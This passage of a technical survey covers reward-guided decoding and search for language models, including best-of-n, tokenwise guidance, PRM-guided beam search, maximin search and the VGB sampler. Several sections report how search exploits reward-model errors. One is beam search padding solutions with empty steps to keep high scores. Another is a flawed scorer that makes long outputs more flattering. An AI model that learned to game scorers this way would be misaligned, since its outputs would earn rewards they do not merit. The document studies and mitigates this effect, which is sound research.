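But uncertainty may not be the best way to find segment boundaries. Ending each segment at a period gave a higher reward (13.44 versus 12.17) and slightly higher ratings from both GPT-4 and Claude 3. It also generated about 55% more text, so stronger selection may explain the difference. The benefit may come from scoring complete phrases or sentences, however the system finds them.

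Li and colleagues' claim about value functions conflicts with their finding that longer prefixes have higher rewards on average. Under the reference model, the average of a true value function is the same at every length. More text raises or lowers the forecast for a particular response, but these changes cancel out across responses. Because average rewards rise with length, Li and colleagues raise the target with length too, which corrects for some of the error. The reward model can still rank segments usefully, but its score isn't a forecast of the final reward.

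A second reward model gives mixed evidence on whether the gains are real. With Mistral-7B as the reference model, CARDS raised the guiding model's average reward from 5.05 to 12.49, but a reward model built on LLaMA-7B gave nearly the same score with and without it (6.14 and 6.05). With the roles reversed, the second model's score rose clearly, from 1.58 to 3.89. The first result shows that one model's reward can rise sharply while another's barely changes. It doesn't prove that CARDS exploited errors, because reward models also differ in which responses they score highly.

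CARDS can also make responses much less varied. For their FaRMA paper, Rashid and colleagues generated ten responses to each dialogue prompt and measured how much the wording overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.86 for CARDS and 0.29 for the reference model.

### Errors that best-of-n avoids

Best-of-n scores only finished text, so the arbitrary scores in Rashid and colleagues' theorem can't affect it. It also avoids errors caused by how tokenwise methods present fragments to the reward model.

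Some implementations add an end marker to each fragment before scoring it, as Wang and colleagues do for their version of ARGS. The marker makes the fragment resemble the training examples, but the reward model then scores it as a complete reply. "The reviews were" is a poor complete reply, even if it could continue into a good one. Scoring fragments this way could favor openings that sound complete early over those that build toward a better answer.

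Tokens can also end in the middle of a word. A candidate such as "un" might become "unanimous" or "unfair", but it gets only one score. Li and colleagues found that ARGS gave worse results when the language model and the reward model divided text into different tokens. They suspect this is because adding one token sometimes doesn't change the length of the reward model's input.

These errors don't always make tokenwise selection worse overall. Li and colleagues compared ARGS with best-of-20, which took almost exactly as long. With LLaMA-7B, GPT-4 rated the two almost equally (5.82 for ARGS and 5.80 for best-of-20). With Mistral-7B, ARGS scored much higher than best-of-20 on the guiding reward model (8.85 against 7.61), but its GPT-4 rating was only slightly higher (7.57 against 7.45). The LLaMA-based reward model gave those ARGS responses 2.05, far below the 6.05 it gave unguided ones.

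## Searching step by step through mathematical reasoning

Written mathematics is already divided into steps, usually a line or a short paragraph each. A fixed-length block can end in the middle of a phrase, but a finished step contains a claim that a scorer can check.

The standard way to select among steps is *step-level beam search*, which develops several partial solutions side by side. With a budget of 16 candidates and room for four partial solutions, it works as follows:

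1. The language model writes 16 versions of the first step.
2. A process reward model (PRM) scores them. The system keeps the four with the highest scores and discards the rest.
3. The language model writes four continuations of each partial solution the system kept, which makes 16 candidates again.
4. The system repeats the scoring and pruning until the solutions end, then chooses an answer from the finished ones.

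The beam width is the number of partial solutions kept after each round, although some papers use the term for the number of continuations. The width determines how much of the selection happens before the solutions are finished. With a width of 16, each partial solution gets one continuation and the system discards nothing until the end, so the procedure is the same as best-of-16. With a width of 1, it is blockwise best-of-16 with a reasoning step as the block.

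### Early results

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, made an early comparison of beam search and best-of-n, using PaLM 2-S*, a long-outdated Google model, on 500 problems from the MATH competition set. They first trained a PRM on a public set of human-labeled steps, but even best-of-n easily exploited its errors. They suspect that the labels transferred badly because GPT-4 had written the solutions in that set. The PRM they used instead estimated the chance that the reference model would reach the right answer from a given step.

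With small budgets, beam search clearly beat best-of-n, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew toward 256 solutions, and it often fell behind. A variant called lookahead search generated up to three further steps before scoring each candidate, which should make the scores more accurate. It generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget, partly because the extra steps used up compute.

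Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them in a single attempt. On the two easiest levels, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew, while best-of-n did not. On the next two, beam search was consistently more accurate than best-of-n. On the hardest level, no method made much progress.

Their explanation is that independent attempts at an easy problem already include many right answers, so a stronger search mostly amplifies features that the PRM wrongly rewards. On a harder problem, right answers are rare among independent attempts, and even imperfect guidance helps find them. Choosing the method by difficulty almost matched best-of-64 with only 16 solutions, not counting the 2,048 samples per problem that they drew to estimate difficulty.

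Some of beam search's solutions show how it exploited the PRM. In a problem about converting between invented units, the step scores climb from 0.21 to 0.92 as the solution reaches the right answer, 40. The solution then adds "And we're done!" (0.91) and "And that is our final answer" (0.90), repeats both lines, and ends with several empty steps. Other solutions are only one or two steps long.

The padding did no harm in that example because the answer was already right, but it suggests why search might favor empty steps. A line that adds nothing keeps a score of about 0.9, while a line with new reasoning could lower it. A solution of one or two steps also has few places where its score can fall. A model trained to maximize these scores could learn to pad its solutions or keep them very short.

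The point at which beam search falls behind best-of-n varies. In the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, which used a stronger mathematics model, beam search was still ahead at 256 candidates.

### Counting a problem as solved if any path is right

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) found that search fell behind independent sampling much sooner. They fine-tuned two language models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and tested them on GSM8K and MATH-500. They guided the search with either a PRM trained on labels of step correctness or a value model trained to predict whether a partial solution would end in the right answer. They compared the finished solutions from each search with an equal number of independently sampled ones.

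With a single solution on GSM8K, PRM-guided search was more than 20 percentage points ahead. Independent sampling had overtaken it by 16 solutions and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, independent sampling overtook the value model's search at only four solutions. The table shows the lead of search over independent sampling for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points:

| MATH level | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
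|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

The gap widened on unfamiliar problems. When Yu and colleagues left level 5 out of the training data, the value model's deficit on that level grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points.

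These results seem to contradict those of Snell and colleagues, whose beam search did best on fairly hard problems. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two groups measured success. Snell and colleagues scored the one answer the system returned, while Yu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of the finished solutions was right.

That measure favors independent samples. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds 10% of the time, 32 attempts will include at least one right answer 97% of the time. Now suppose that search raises the success rate of each path to 40%, but all 32 paths share their early steps and succeed or fail together. They will include a right answer only 40% of the time, even though each path is four times as likely to be right as an independent attempt.

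Yu and colleagues point out that their measure suits tasks where a computer can check every attempt, such as formal proofs. It is less informative about a system that has to return one answer without knowing which is right. The search also used more compute for the same number of solutions, because it drew eight candidate steps for every path it kept and so generated roughly eight times as much text.

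### Pruning every valid path

To find out why search failed, Yu and colleagues traced the problems left unsolved by value-model searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step. In 77 to 89% of these failures, the search discarded all its valid partial solutions at some step. In the rest, the language model produced no valid candidate at some step. They did not repeat this analysis for PRM-guided search.

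Their definition of "valid" probably overstates how often the scorer is at fault. They completed each candidate several times (4 on GSM8K, 16 on MATH) and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. If all 64 candidates on a hard MATH problem have the same 1 in 1,000 chance of success per completion, at least one will count as valid 64% of the time by luck. Keeping 8 of the 64 will usually discard that candidate, which the analysis records as a selection failure even though a perfect scorer would have rated all the candidates equally.

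A test of random selection gives clearer evidence of a problem with the scorer. Instead of keeping the eight highest-scoring candidates, Yu and colleagues drew eight at random with a preference for high scores. At the weakest preference, a candidate scoring 1 was only about 11% more likely to be drawn than one scoring 0. This nearly random selection was 6.1% better on MATH than the normal rule at keeping at least one valid path. The top-scoring candidates may have been so similar that they tended to be wrong together.

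### Search and best-of-n on final answers

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, compared the accuracy of the single answer each method returned. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and its companion PRM on 23 sets of problems, ranging from school arithmetic to competitions. The table gives accuracy averaged over the 23 sets and the total amount of text generated:

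| Method | Accuracy | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, by the PRM's score for the last step | 72.7% | 82 million |
| Most common answer among 8, without the PRM | 71.4% | 82 million |
| Keep the best of 6 candidate steps | 71.6% | 56 million |
| Keep the best of 20 candidate steps | 71.2% | 187 million |
| Beam search, 4 paths with 6 continuations each | 71.8% | 202 million |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 million |

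Beam search was slightly less accurate than best-of-8, though the difference was not statistically significant, and it generated about two and a half times as much text. Keeping the best of six steps was significantly less accurate than best-of-8 but generated a third less text, so the paper's conclusion that search takes more computation doesn't apply to every version.

Selecting harder for high step scores did not help. Going from 6 to 20 candidates per step more than tripled the amount of text generated without raising accuracy. Cinquin and colleagues also designed an algorithm that keeps sampling versions of a step until a higher score no longer seems worth more sampling. It reached 70.5% or 71.4%, depending on how heavily they penalized extra sampling, and both were significantly worse than best-of-8. This is weaker over-optimization than Snell and colleagues saw on easy problems, because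 accuracy mostly stayed level instead of falling.

Monte Carlo tree search completes partial solutions and judges them by the PRM's scores for the finished versions, so it avoids relying on scores for unfinished work. Its average is low because of one set, MMLU-STEM, where it scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that set, it averages 73.0%, slightly above best-of-8's 72.6%, but it used 11 times as much text.

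On 79.8% of problems, at least one of the eight independent solutions was right, so the PRM missed some right answers even among finished solutions. Beam search uses the same PRM earlier and more often.

### A lower bound on choosing a doomed path

In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (August 2026), Joo and Klabjan proved a lower limit on how often such a search goes wrong. They call a partial solution viable if some continuation reaches the right answer, and doomed if none does. Because a model can backtrack and correct a mistake, almost no partial solution is literally doomed, so in practice the term has to mean "very unlikely to recover".

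They treat each PRM score as the sum of a true value, a fixed bias and normally distributed random noise that is independent for each candidate. In the simplest case, the search keeps only the highest-scoring candidate, which may be a doomed one whose noise happened to be high. The largest upward error tends to grow with the number of candidates, which is an *extreme-value* effect.

Suppose there are v viable and d doomed candidates. Let g be the largest gap between the noise-free scores of a viable and a doomed candidate, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The proof sets a cutoff at a standard deviations above the noise-free score of the best viable candidate, where a can be negative:

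- Each viable candidate scores below the cutoff with probability at least Φ(a), so all of them do with probability at least Φ(a)^v.
- A doomed candidate needs a noise value of at most g + a to reach the cutoff. At least one of them exceeds it with probability at least 1 − Φ(g + a)^d.
- If both things happen, the top-scoring candidate is doomed. The noise is independent, so the probabilities multiply.

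The probability of choosing a doomed candidate is therefore at least

Φ(a)^v × [1 − Φ(g + a)^d].

This holds for any a, so the best bound comes from the a that makes the expression largest.

With 2 viable and 14 doomed candidates and a gap of two standard deviations, the best cutoff is a = −0.15. Each viable candidate is below it 44% of the time, and both are below it 19% of the time. Each doomed candidate exceeds it only 3.2% of the time, but at least one of the 14 does 37% of the time. Multiplying 19% by 37% gives a risk of at least 7.1% at this step.

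The search can't undo a wrong choice, so the risk accumulates over a solution. If each of ten steps carries at least this 7.1% risk, the search picks a doomed path at some point with probability at least 1 − 0.929^10, or about 52%.

The true risk is higher, because a doomed candidate can also win when it and its viable rivals are on the same side of the cutoff. If the viable candidates are all equally good and the doomed ones are all two standard deviations worse, the risk is 19% per step and 88% over ten steps.

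### How keeping more paths helps

With a beam width of 4, the search loses every viable path only if at least four doomed candidates outrank both viable ones. Joo and Klabjan extend their bound to this case by replacing the chance that one doomed candidate exceeds the cutoff with the chance that four do. A lower bound can fall without the risk itself falling, so the table also gives the exact risk for equally good viable candidates and equally bad doomed ones:

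| Paths kept | Lower bound, one step | Exact risk, one step | Exact risk, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1% | 19% | 88% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 14% |

The last column assumes that every step again offers 2 viable and 14 doomed candidates. Under these assumptions, keeping four paths instead of one removes most of the risk.

But this protection depends on the PRM's scoring errors being independent. If the PRM overrates a particular mistake and four candidates all make it, that one scoring error can put all four at the top, and keeping four near-identical paths then protects little better than keeping one.

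### What random noise cannot explain

Random noise explains why search often fails to keep a viable path, but not why drawing more candidates would make the results worse. Suppose one candidate in eight is viable and the gap is again two standard deviations. Keeping only the top-scoring candidate then preserves a viable path 71% of the time with 8 candidates, 81% with 16 and 93% with 64. With more candidates, more nonviable ones score high by luck, but so do more viable ones, and a very high score is more likely to belong to a viable candidate.

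Dalal, Hallak and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (March 2026) by assuming that only one candidate is correct, however many there are. They calculate that for a gap of g standard deviations, the largest useful number of candidates is about 1 + e^(g²/2), or roughly 8 when g is 2. With more candidates than that, they expect search to do worse than an unselected sample.

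Their own model doesn't support such a strict limit. With 8 candidates, the single correct one gets the top score 71% of the time, while a random pick would find it 12.5% of the time. With 101 candidates, the figures are 32% and 1%. Adding wrong candidates makes the right one harder to find, but picking the top-scoring candidate is still much better than picking at random.

Dalal and colleagues tested their argument on 5,975 questions with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They kept up to four paths and drew up to 16 candidates per step. With a PRM as the scorer, search with four paths raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points over a single sample. When they instead scored by perplexity, favoring text to which the language model itself assigned high probability, accuracy stayed level for one model and fell by 5.4 and 3.9 points for the other two, although the margins of error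 were wide.

If those falls are real, independent noise can't explain them. Such noise slows improvement but can't reverse it, as in Gao and colleagues' analysis of best-of-n, so the scorer's errors must be systematic. Perplexity, for example, favors fluent and predictable text whether or not the reasoning is correct.

Yu and colleagues found a similar sign of systematic error when they sampled up to 256 candidates for the first step. With more candidates, more problems had at least one valid candidate, but the chance that the scorer kept a valid one rose only slightly, leveled off or fell. If independent noise were the only problem, that chance should have kept rising.

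### Whether scores improve with depth

Joo and Klabjan assume that PRM scores become more reliable as a solution progresses, because the final answer is closer. Cinquin and colleagues write that reliability "degrades with reasoning depth", which sounds like the opposite.

Their measurements in fact agree with the assumption. The correlation between a step's score and whether the solution turned out to be right was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. By "depth" they mean distance back from the end, so the early scores are less reliable.

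However, the correlation is lower partly because the outcome of a partial solution isn't settled yet, not just because of scoring errors. Suppose that half of all partial solutions have a 90% chance of ending correctly and the other half have a 50% chance. Scores that matched these chances exactly would have a correlation of only 0.44 with the final outcome. By the last step, perfect scores could reach a correlation of 1. Joo and Klabjan count only the PRM's errors as noise in their model, so the correlations support their assumption but don't prove it.

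If the assumption is right, much of the risk comes from early steps. With 2 viable and 14 doomed candidates, the lower bound per step is 30% for a gap of one standard deviation, 7% for two and 0.8% for three. The total risk still grows with the length of the solution, but each later step adds less to it. Early steps may have an advantage, though, because the model has had less time to make mistakes and more of the candidates are probably still viable.

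### Keeping paths that differ

Joo and Klabjan's remedy, *maximin search*, penalizes the system for keeping similar paths. It chooses the set of paths with the highest value of

total PRM score − B × √(total similarity).

Total similarity is the sum of each path's similarity to every path in the set, including itself. The similarity between two paths is computed from the PRM's internal representations of them, and ranges from near 0 for very different paths to 1 for identical ones. B sets the strength of the penalty.

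For example, suppose the system can keep two of three paths. A scores 0.90, and B, which is nearly the same solution, scores 0.88. C takes another approach and scores 0.80. The similarity is 0.95 between A and B and 0.2 between A and C. With a penalty strength of 0.3, keeping A and B gives 1.78 − 0.3 × √3.9, or 1.19. Keeping A and C gives 1.70 − 0.3 × √2.4, or 1.24. Maximin search therefore keeps A and C, while ordinary beam search would keep A and B.

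The penalty follows from an assumption that the PRM makes similar errors on similar paths. Joo and Klabjan prove that if those errors vary smoothly enough, the penalty equals the largest possible total error for the chosen set. Maximin search therefore picks the set with the best worst case. The penalty can't help a search that keeps a single path, because it is then the same for every candidate.

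Setting the penalty strength properly requires knowing the PRM's errors. When true step scores are unavailable, Joo and Klabjan substitute the largest variation in PRM scores within a path. They acknowledge that this is a heuristic, not a real estimate of the error.

They tested the method with two small language models and a PRM of 1.5 billion parameters. The searches kept a quarter of the candidates at each step. These are the accuracies on MATH-500:

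| Language model | Budget | Best-of-n | Ordinary beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Maximin search was best in all four cases and added less than 1% to the running time. On GSM8K, its accuracy ranged from 0.2 points below to 1.8 points above that of ordinary beam search.

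The paper's headline improvement of 17 to 35% is misleading because it averages relative gains. The two AIME test sets have only 30 problems each, and the models solved few of them. In one case accuracy rose from 4.4% to 8.9%, which is between one and two extra problems but counts as a gain of more than 100%. The gains of up to 4.4 points on MATH-500 are a better guide.

Maximin search was also less sensitive to noise in the PRM's scores. On 100 MATH-500 problems, Joo and Klabjan added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the scores. Accuracy fell by 16.9% of its original value with ordinary beam search but by only 5.4% with maximin search. If the scores run from 0 to 1, as they do for many PRMs, that much noise leaves very little of the original ranking. Much of the benefit may then come from keeping varied paths, which would agree with Yu and colleagues' success with nearly random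 selection. Joo and Klabjan did not include a version that ignored the PRM and selected only for variety, which would test this explanation.

Changing the selection rule leaves the scorer's errors in place, so another approach is to improve the scorer. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used about 8,000 step labels to train a PRM that writes out a check of every step before it judges the solution. In beam search on 100 MATH-500 problems, a version with 1.5 billion parameters guided the language model to higher accuracy than a conventional PRM trained on about 90 times as many labels. Writing out the checks takes extra compute for every candidate, which leaves less for exploring more paths.

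## Small scoring errors that accumulate during generation

In step-by-step search, much of the damage comes from single bad choices, when the scorer ranks a path that cannot succeed above every viable one. A scorer can also distort a response through a long series of choices, none of which is clearly wrong. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) worked out how such errors build up and designed a sampling method that keeps them from accumulating.

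They aim to sample from the tilted distribution, not to find the highest-scoring response. They call each unit of selection (a token or a block) an action, and H is the number of actions in a response.

### Accepting whole responses or single actions

Rejection sampling draws a candidate from the reference model and accepts it with a probability proportional to some weight. After a rejection, it draws again.

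The whole-response sampler applies this test only to finished responses, and it reproduces the tilted distribution exactly. The weight is e^(reward/β). If the reward is a yes-or-no check, the weight is instead 1 for an acceptable response and 0 for any other.

The action sampler applies the test to each action in turn, using the score of the text so far plus that action as the weight. It is also exact if this score equals the average weight of the possible completions, which is the look-ahead factor described earlier.

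The computation each sampler needs depends on coverage. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by the average ratio of target to reference probability, while Rohatgi and colleagues use the largest ratio. Coverage by response is the largest ratio for any whole response, and coverage by action is the largest ratio for any single action, given the text before it.

Suppose a response has 32 positions, the reference model picks between two equally likely tokens at each, and only one of the possible responses is acceptable. Each correct token is twice as likely under the target as under the reference model, so coverage by action is 2. Coverage by response is 2^32, so the whole-response sampler needs about 4.3 billion responses on average, while the action sampler needs about 64 tokens. For H positions, the whole-response sampler needs 2^H responses on average and the action sampler needs 2H tokens.

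Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm without a prefix scorer needs a number of evaluations proportional to coverage by response, however it uses the final scores. The saving therefore depends entirely on the prefix scorer.

### A slight preference for one letter

Their main example uses strings of the letters a, b and c. The reference model writes each letter with equal probability, and a string is acceptable if it contains no c, so the target distribution is uniform over strings of a and b. The correct score for a prefix without a c is (2/3)^(letters remaining), the probability that the remaining letters also contain no c. The flawed scorer multiplies this by 1 + ε whenever the prefix ends in a.

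With ε = 0.1, the action sampler picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%. Over 400 positions, it writes on average about 9.5 more a's than it would at 50%. The count has a standard deviation of 10, so the excess is about one standard deviation. Over 10,000 positions, the excess is 238, or nearly five standard deviations of 50 each. The excess grows in proportion to length, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of length.

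Someone guessing from one string whether it came from the flawed sampler or a correct one would be right 68% of the time at 400 letters and 99% at 10,000. At 10,000 letters, the flawed sampler produces any given string with equal numbers of a's and b's about 85,000 times less often than it should, and any given string with fewer a's even less often.

An accuracy test would not detect the problem, because every string is still acceptable. If a stood for a flattering phrase and b for a neutral one, long responses would reliably be more flattering than the reward justified. The whole-response sampler does not have this bias, but it would need about 10^70 attempts to produce one acceptable string of 400 letters.

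Longer actions reduce the bias in this example because the scorer errs only on the last letter of the text it scores. If the sampler accepts blocks of 16 letters, only one letter in 16 is biased, and the shift over 10,000 letters falls from nearly five standard deviations to 0.3. But only about one in 660 random 16-letter blocks contains no c, so the sampler generates roughly 440 times as much text as it would accepting one letter at a time.

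### A score that arrives one step late

A scorer can also fail by reflecting each action's effect one action late. Suppose the reference model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, the reward is the share of 1s, and the tilt is strong enough that the target has 73% 1s. The delayed scorer gives each text the score that would be correct if its last digit were removed. This score is always within a factor of 1.9 of the correct one.

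Both candidates for the next digit get the same score because they share all the earlier digits. The action sampler therefore picks each half the time, and the guidance has no effect. By the time the scorer registers a 0, the sampler can no longer change that digit.

Longer blocks help again. With 16-digit blocks, the delay hides only the last digit of each block, so the sampler chooses the other 15 correctly and the average share of 1s rises to 72%.

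Rohatgi and colleagues tested a version of this problem with a learned scorer. They built strings from segments of four or five digits, in which the last digit revealed whether an earlier choice in the segment had been right. The scorer learned to read this last digit long before it learned to predict it. During that stage of training, a sampler that can't go back has to guess the right choice in every segment, which happens about once in 1,000 attempts for ten segments.

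### When prefix errors cancel

Small errors do not accumulate if the prefix scores are consistent, meaning that each prefix's score equals the average score of its one-action extensions, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. Consistent scores are the exact value function of some final reward, though perhaps not the intended one.

The action sampler multiplies the reference probability of each action by the new score divided by the old one. When these ratios are multiplied over a whole response, each intermediate score appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so only the final score remains, divided by a constant. If no final score is wrong by more than 10%, scoring errors change the probability of any response by a factor of at most 1.21, however long the response is.

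The three-letter scorer breaks this rule. For an acceptable text that ends in b, the average score of the extensions is 5% above the text's own score. When the sampler adds an a, the score includes a 10% bonus that disappears after the next letter. All the candidates for that next letter lose the bonus equally, so the loss doesn't affect the choice between them, and the advantage each a had when it was chosen is never cancelled.

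Scorers trained separately from the language model seldom satisfy the rule exactly. Ordinary training fits the score at each length to the final rewards without requiring the scores at neighboring lengths to agree. The CD-Q method of Mudgal and colleagues encourages agreement by using the weighted average of the next scores as its training target, but doesn't guarantee it.

Another option is to train a second language model and define the prefix score from the ratio of its probabilities to the reference model's. These scores are consistent by construction, although consistency doesn't protect against a bad final reward. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this consistency explains why earlier experiments found such implicit scorers better at guiding small choices, though they may be harder to learn.

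### Sampling with deletions

The method that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, VGB, can delete its most recent action. It generalizes a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum devised in 1989 to sample solutions to counting problems. VGB starts from an empty response and repeats these steps:

1. With probability one half, it does nothing. The proof needs this pause, but the practical version leaves it out.
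2. Otherwise, it gives deletion of the last action a weight equal to the current text's score.
3. It gives each possible next action a weight equal to the reference model's probability for that action times the score of the extended text.
4. It picks one of these moves in proportion to its weight.

The walk has nothing to delete at the start, and its only possible move from a complete response is to delete. It runs for a fixed number of steps, and the system reruns it if it ends on an unfinished text.

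Suppose the current text scores 0.4 and has two equally likely extensions that score 0.6 and 0.2. The weights are 0.4 for deletion and 0.3 and 0.1 for the extensions, so VGB deletes half the time. If both extensions instead score 0.1, it deletes 80% of the time. In the late-score example, VGB deletes a newly written 0 65% of the time and a newly written 1 41% of the time, so it uses information that comes too late for the action sampler.

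Over a long walk, errors in prefix scores change how much time VGB spends on unfinished texts, but not how often one finished response appears relative to another. Each link between a text and its extension has a fixed weight, the reference model's probability of writing the longer text times the longer text's score. VGB picks among the links at its current position in proportion to these weights, so it eventually spends time at each text in proportion to the total weight of that text's links. A finished response has a single link, so its share depends only on its reference probability and its final score, as in the tilted distribution.

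If every prefix score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the correct one and the final scores are exact, VGB can get as close to the tilted distribution as desired. The number of steps this takes grows with H² × (1 + ε)^4. Because a run may end on an unfinished response, the total computation grows with H³, but a modified walk that stays longer on finished responses reduces this to H².

For a response of 128 tokens, H² is about 16,000, while the action sampler makes 128 choices. Dividing the response into blocks of 16 tokens reduces H² to 64, but each move then requires more samples because coverage by action is higher for longer blocks. VGB also has to make its moves one after another.

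The guarantee depends on exact final scores. A program can check exactly whether code is valid, but a chatbot's final score usually comes from a reward model. In that case, VGB still removes the scoring errors that arise only in unfinished text, but it exploits overrated finished responses as much as exact tilting would.

### Accuracy on ordinary text is not enough

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for scorers that are accurate only on average over text from the tilted distribution, which nobody can sample in advance. Accuracy on the reference model's own text is easier to measure but is not enough for the guarantee.

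In one counterexample, a response has 32 binary digits and earns a reward only if it begins with sixteen zeros, which happens once in 65,536 attempts. Among the responses that do, one ending earns far more than the others. The scorer is exact for the first sixteen digits but provides no information about which ending is best. Its average error on ordinary text is at most 1/65,536, because ordinary text almost never begins with sixteen zeros. Yet for some choice of the best ending, any sampler that relies on this scorer finds the best response at most once in 65,536 attempts, while the target would return it at least half the time.

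Huang and colleagues bounded the damage from best-of-n using only the reward model's error on the reference model's responses. No such bound exists for step-by-step guidance, because each choice can lead further into text that the reference model rarely writes.

### Brackets in blocks of 1 to 16 tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues compared VGB with blockwise selection using a small language model trained from scratch on correctly nested strings of 32 brackets. The brackets were round or square, and 80% were square. When given an unusual opening of 16 round brackets, the model completed it correctly only 2.8% of the time.

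They trained a prefix scorer on 10,000 completions and drew 3,000 from each method without access to the true final reward. The table covers blockwise best-of-K. Each cell gives the share of correct completions, with the number of different correct completions in parentheses:

| Block length | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 86.8% (79) | 97.5% (18) | 96.4% (3) | 92.6% (1) |
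| 2 tokens | 64.4% (78) | 88.0% (41) | 94.1% (10) | 93.6% (2) |
| 4 tokens | 40.7% (103) | 72.6% (104) | 90.2% (53) | 92.4% (25) |
| 8 tokens | 23.8% (105) | 49.2% (114) | 76.2% (98) | 89.9% (70) |
| 16 tokens | 11.3% (73) | 20.6% (106) | 35.5% (116) | 58.4% (130) |

All block lengths require generating the same amount of text for a given K, so each column compares them at equal numbers of candidates and nearly equal compute. Single tokens gave the highest accuracy up to K = 16, but their accuracy fell by about five points between K = 8 and K = 32. Accuracy for longer blocks had not yet clearly fallen within the range tested. The fall for single tokens is far larger than chance variation in 3,000 samples, although it comes from one opening and one scorer. With more candidates, unlikely tokens appear more often, and the choice depends more on the scorer and less on the reference model.

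Variety fell sooner. With single tokens and K = 32, all roughly 2,800 correct completions were the same string. The experiment did not hold divergence fixed, so the short blocks may show an earlier decline only because they selected more strongly.

VGB got 93.2% right and produced 137 different correct completions, using 393 steps on average. Four of the blockwise settings were more accurate, but none of them produced more than 18 different correct completions. The most accurate setting, best-of-8 on single tokens, sampled only 136 tokens. The step count also understates VGB's computation, because VGB has to score all eight possible next tokens at each step. For a user who needs only one correct answer, blockwise selection was the better choice here.

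The action sampler produced 132 different correct completions, but only 58% of its output was correct. A 3.2% chance of a fatal error at each of the 17 positions would be enough to explain that rate. The first errors often came between the fourth and eighth positions, and the scores fell soon afterward, so deletion could help long before the end.

A version of VGB with *momentum*, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, took only 78 steps, with 96.4% accuracy and 120 different correct completions. In a test with 12 unusual openings and exact final rewards, Rohatgi and colleagues also measured how far the positions of opening brackets differed from those in the target distribution. Ordinary VGB had a lower error than the action sampler on every opening, averaging 0.25 against 0.39. The momentum version lost this advantage and did about as well as the action sampler.

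Some of VGB's remaining error may arise because the practical version stops at the first finished response it reaches, a shortcut the theorem doesn't cover.

### Code and a forbidden letter

The advantage was smaller in a programming task. Rohatgi and colleagues had a language model with 0.5 billion parameters write test cases for a short Python function. Both samplers used an exact validity check on each finished test, so the experiment compared how closely the valid tests matched the target distribution.

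VGB had about 24% less error than the action sampler in the lengths of the lists it generated. The action sampler came slightly closer to the right mix of data types, and VGB produced slightly more distinct tests, but both differences were within the margin of error. VGB's advantage in accuracy, measured separately, disappeared when the scorer used the language model's internal state at only the last token instead of the average over the response so far.

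Another task, writing a sentence without the letter "e", needed no trained scorer. The prefix score checked only whether the text so far obeyed the rule. With this score, the action sampler excludes every token that would break the rule, which is a common technique for forcing output into a required format. This can leave it with no good way to continue. In one example, it produced the word "hamburgars", presumably because the rule blocked the correct spelling after "hamburg". VGB can delete the start of such a word. In most comparisons, GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent.

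### Sampling in proportion to a score or maximizing it

*Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) argues that sampling resists reward-model errors better than searching for the highest score. A small error can change which response scores highest, but it changes the probability of each response only slightly. Suppose one response in a million scores 1 by mistake and all others score 0. A search that finds the highest score always returns that response, while sampling from the tilted distribution with β = 0.2 returns it about once in 7,000 attempts.

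Much of this protection comes from weaker selection. With β = 0.05, sampling returns the same mistake more than 99% of the time. Best-of-n, which picks its highest-scoring sample, also comes close to the tilted distribution at equal divergence. The practical advantage of sampling, as with soft best-of-n, is that more compute need not strengthen selection.

The bracket experiment fits this account. When Rohatgi and colleagues sampled single tokens in proportion to their scores instead of keeping the best, accuracy was 52.7% with 8 candidates and 54.6% with 32. Adding candidates did not lower accuracy, but keeping the best token still achieved 92.6% even after its decline. The scorer was good enough that always choosing its top-scoring token helped more than it hurt.

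Even when the prefix scores are exact, sampling can find a higher reward than beam search. In another example by Rohatgi and colleagues, a response has 20 random binary digits. If the first digit is 1, the reward is always 1/512. If the first digit is 0, the reward is 1 when the last ten digits are all zeros and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1/1,024. Beam search ranks paths by their average reward, so it drops every path that starts with 0, even if it keeps 512 paths. Sampling in proportion to reward returns a response with a reward of 1 a third of the time. If that reward is an error, sampling exploits a flaw that beam search avoids.

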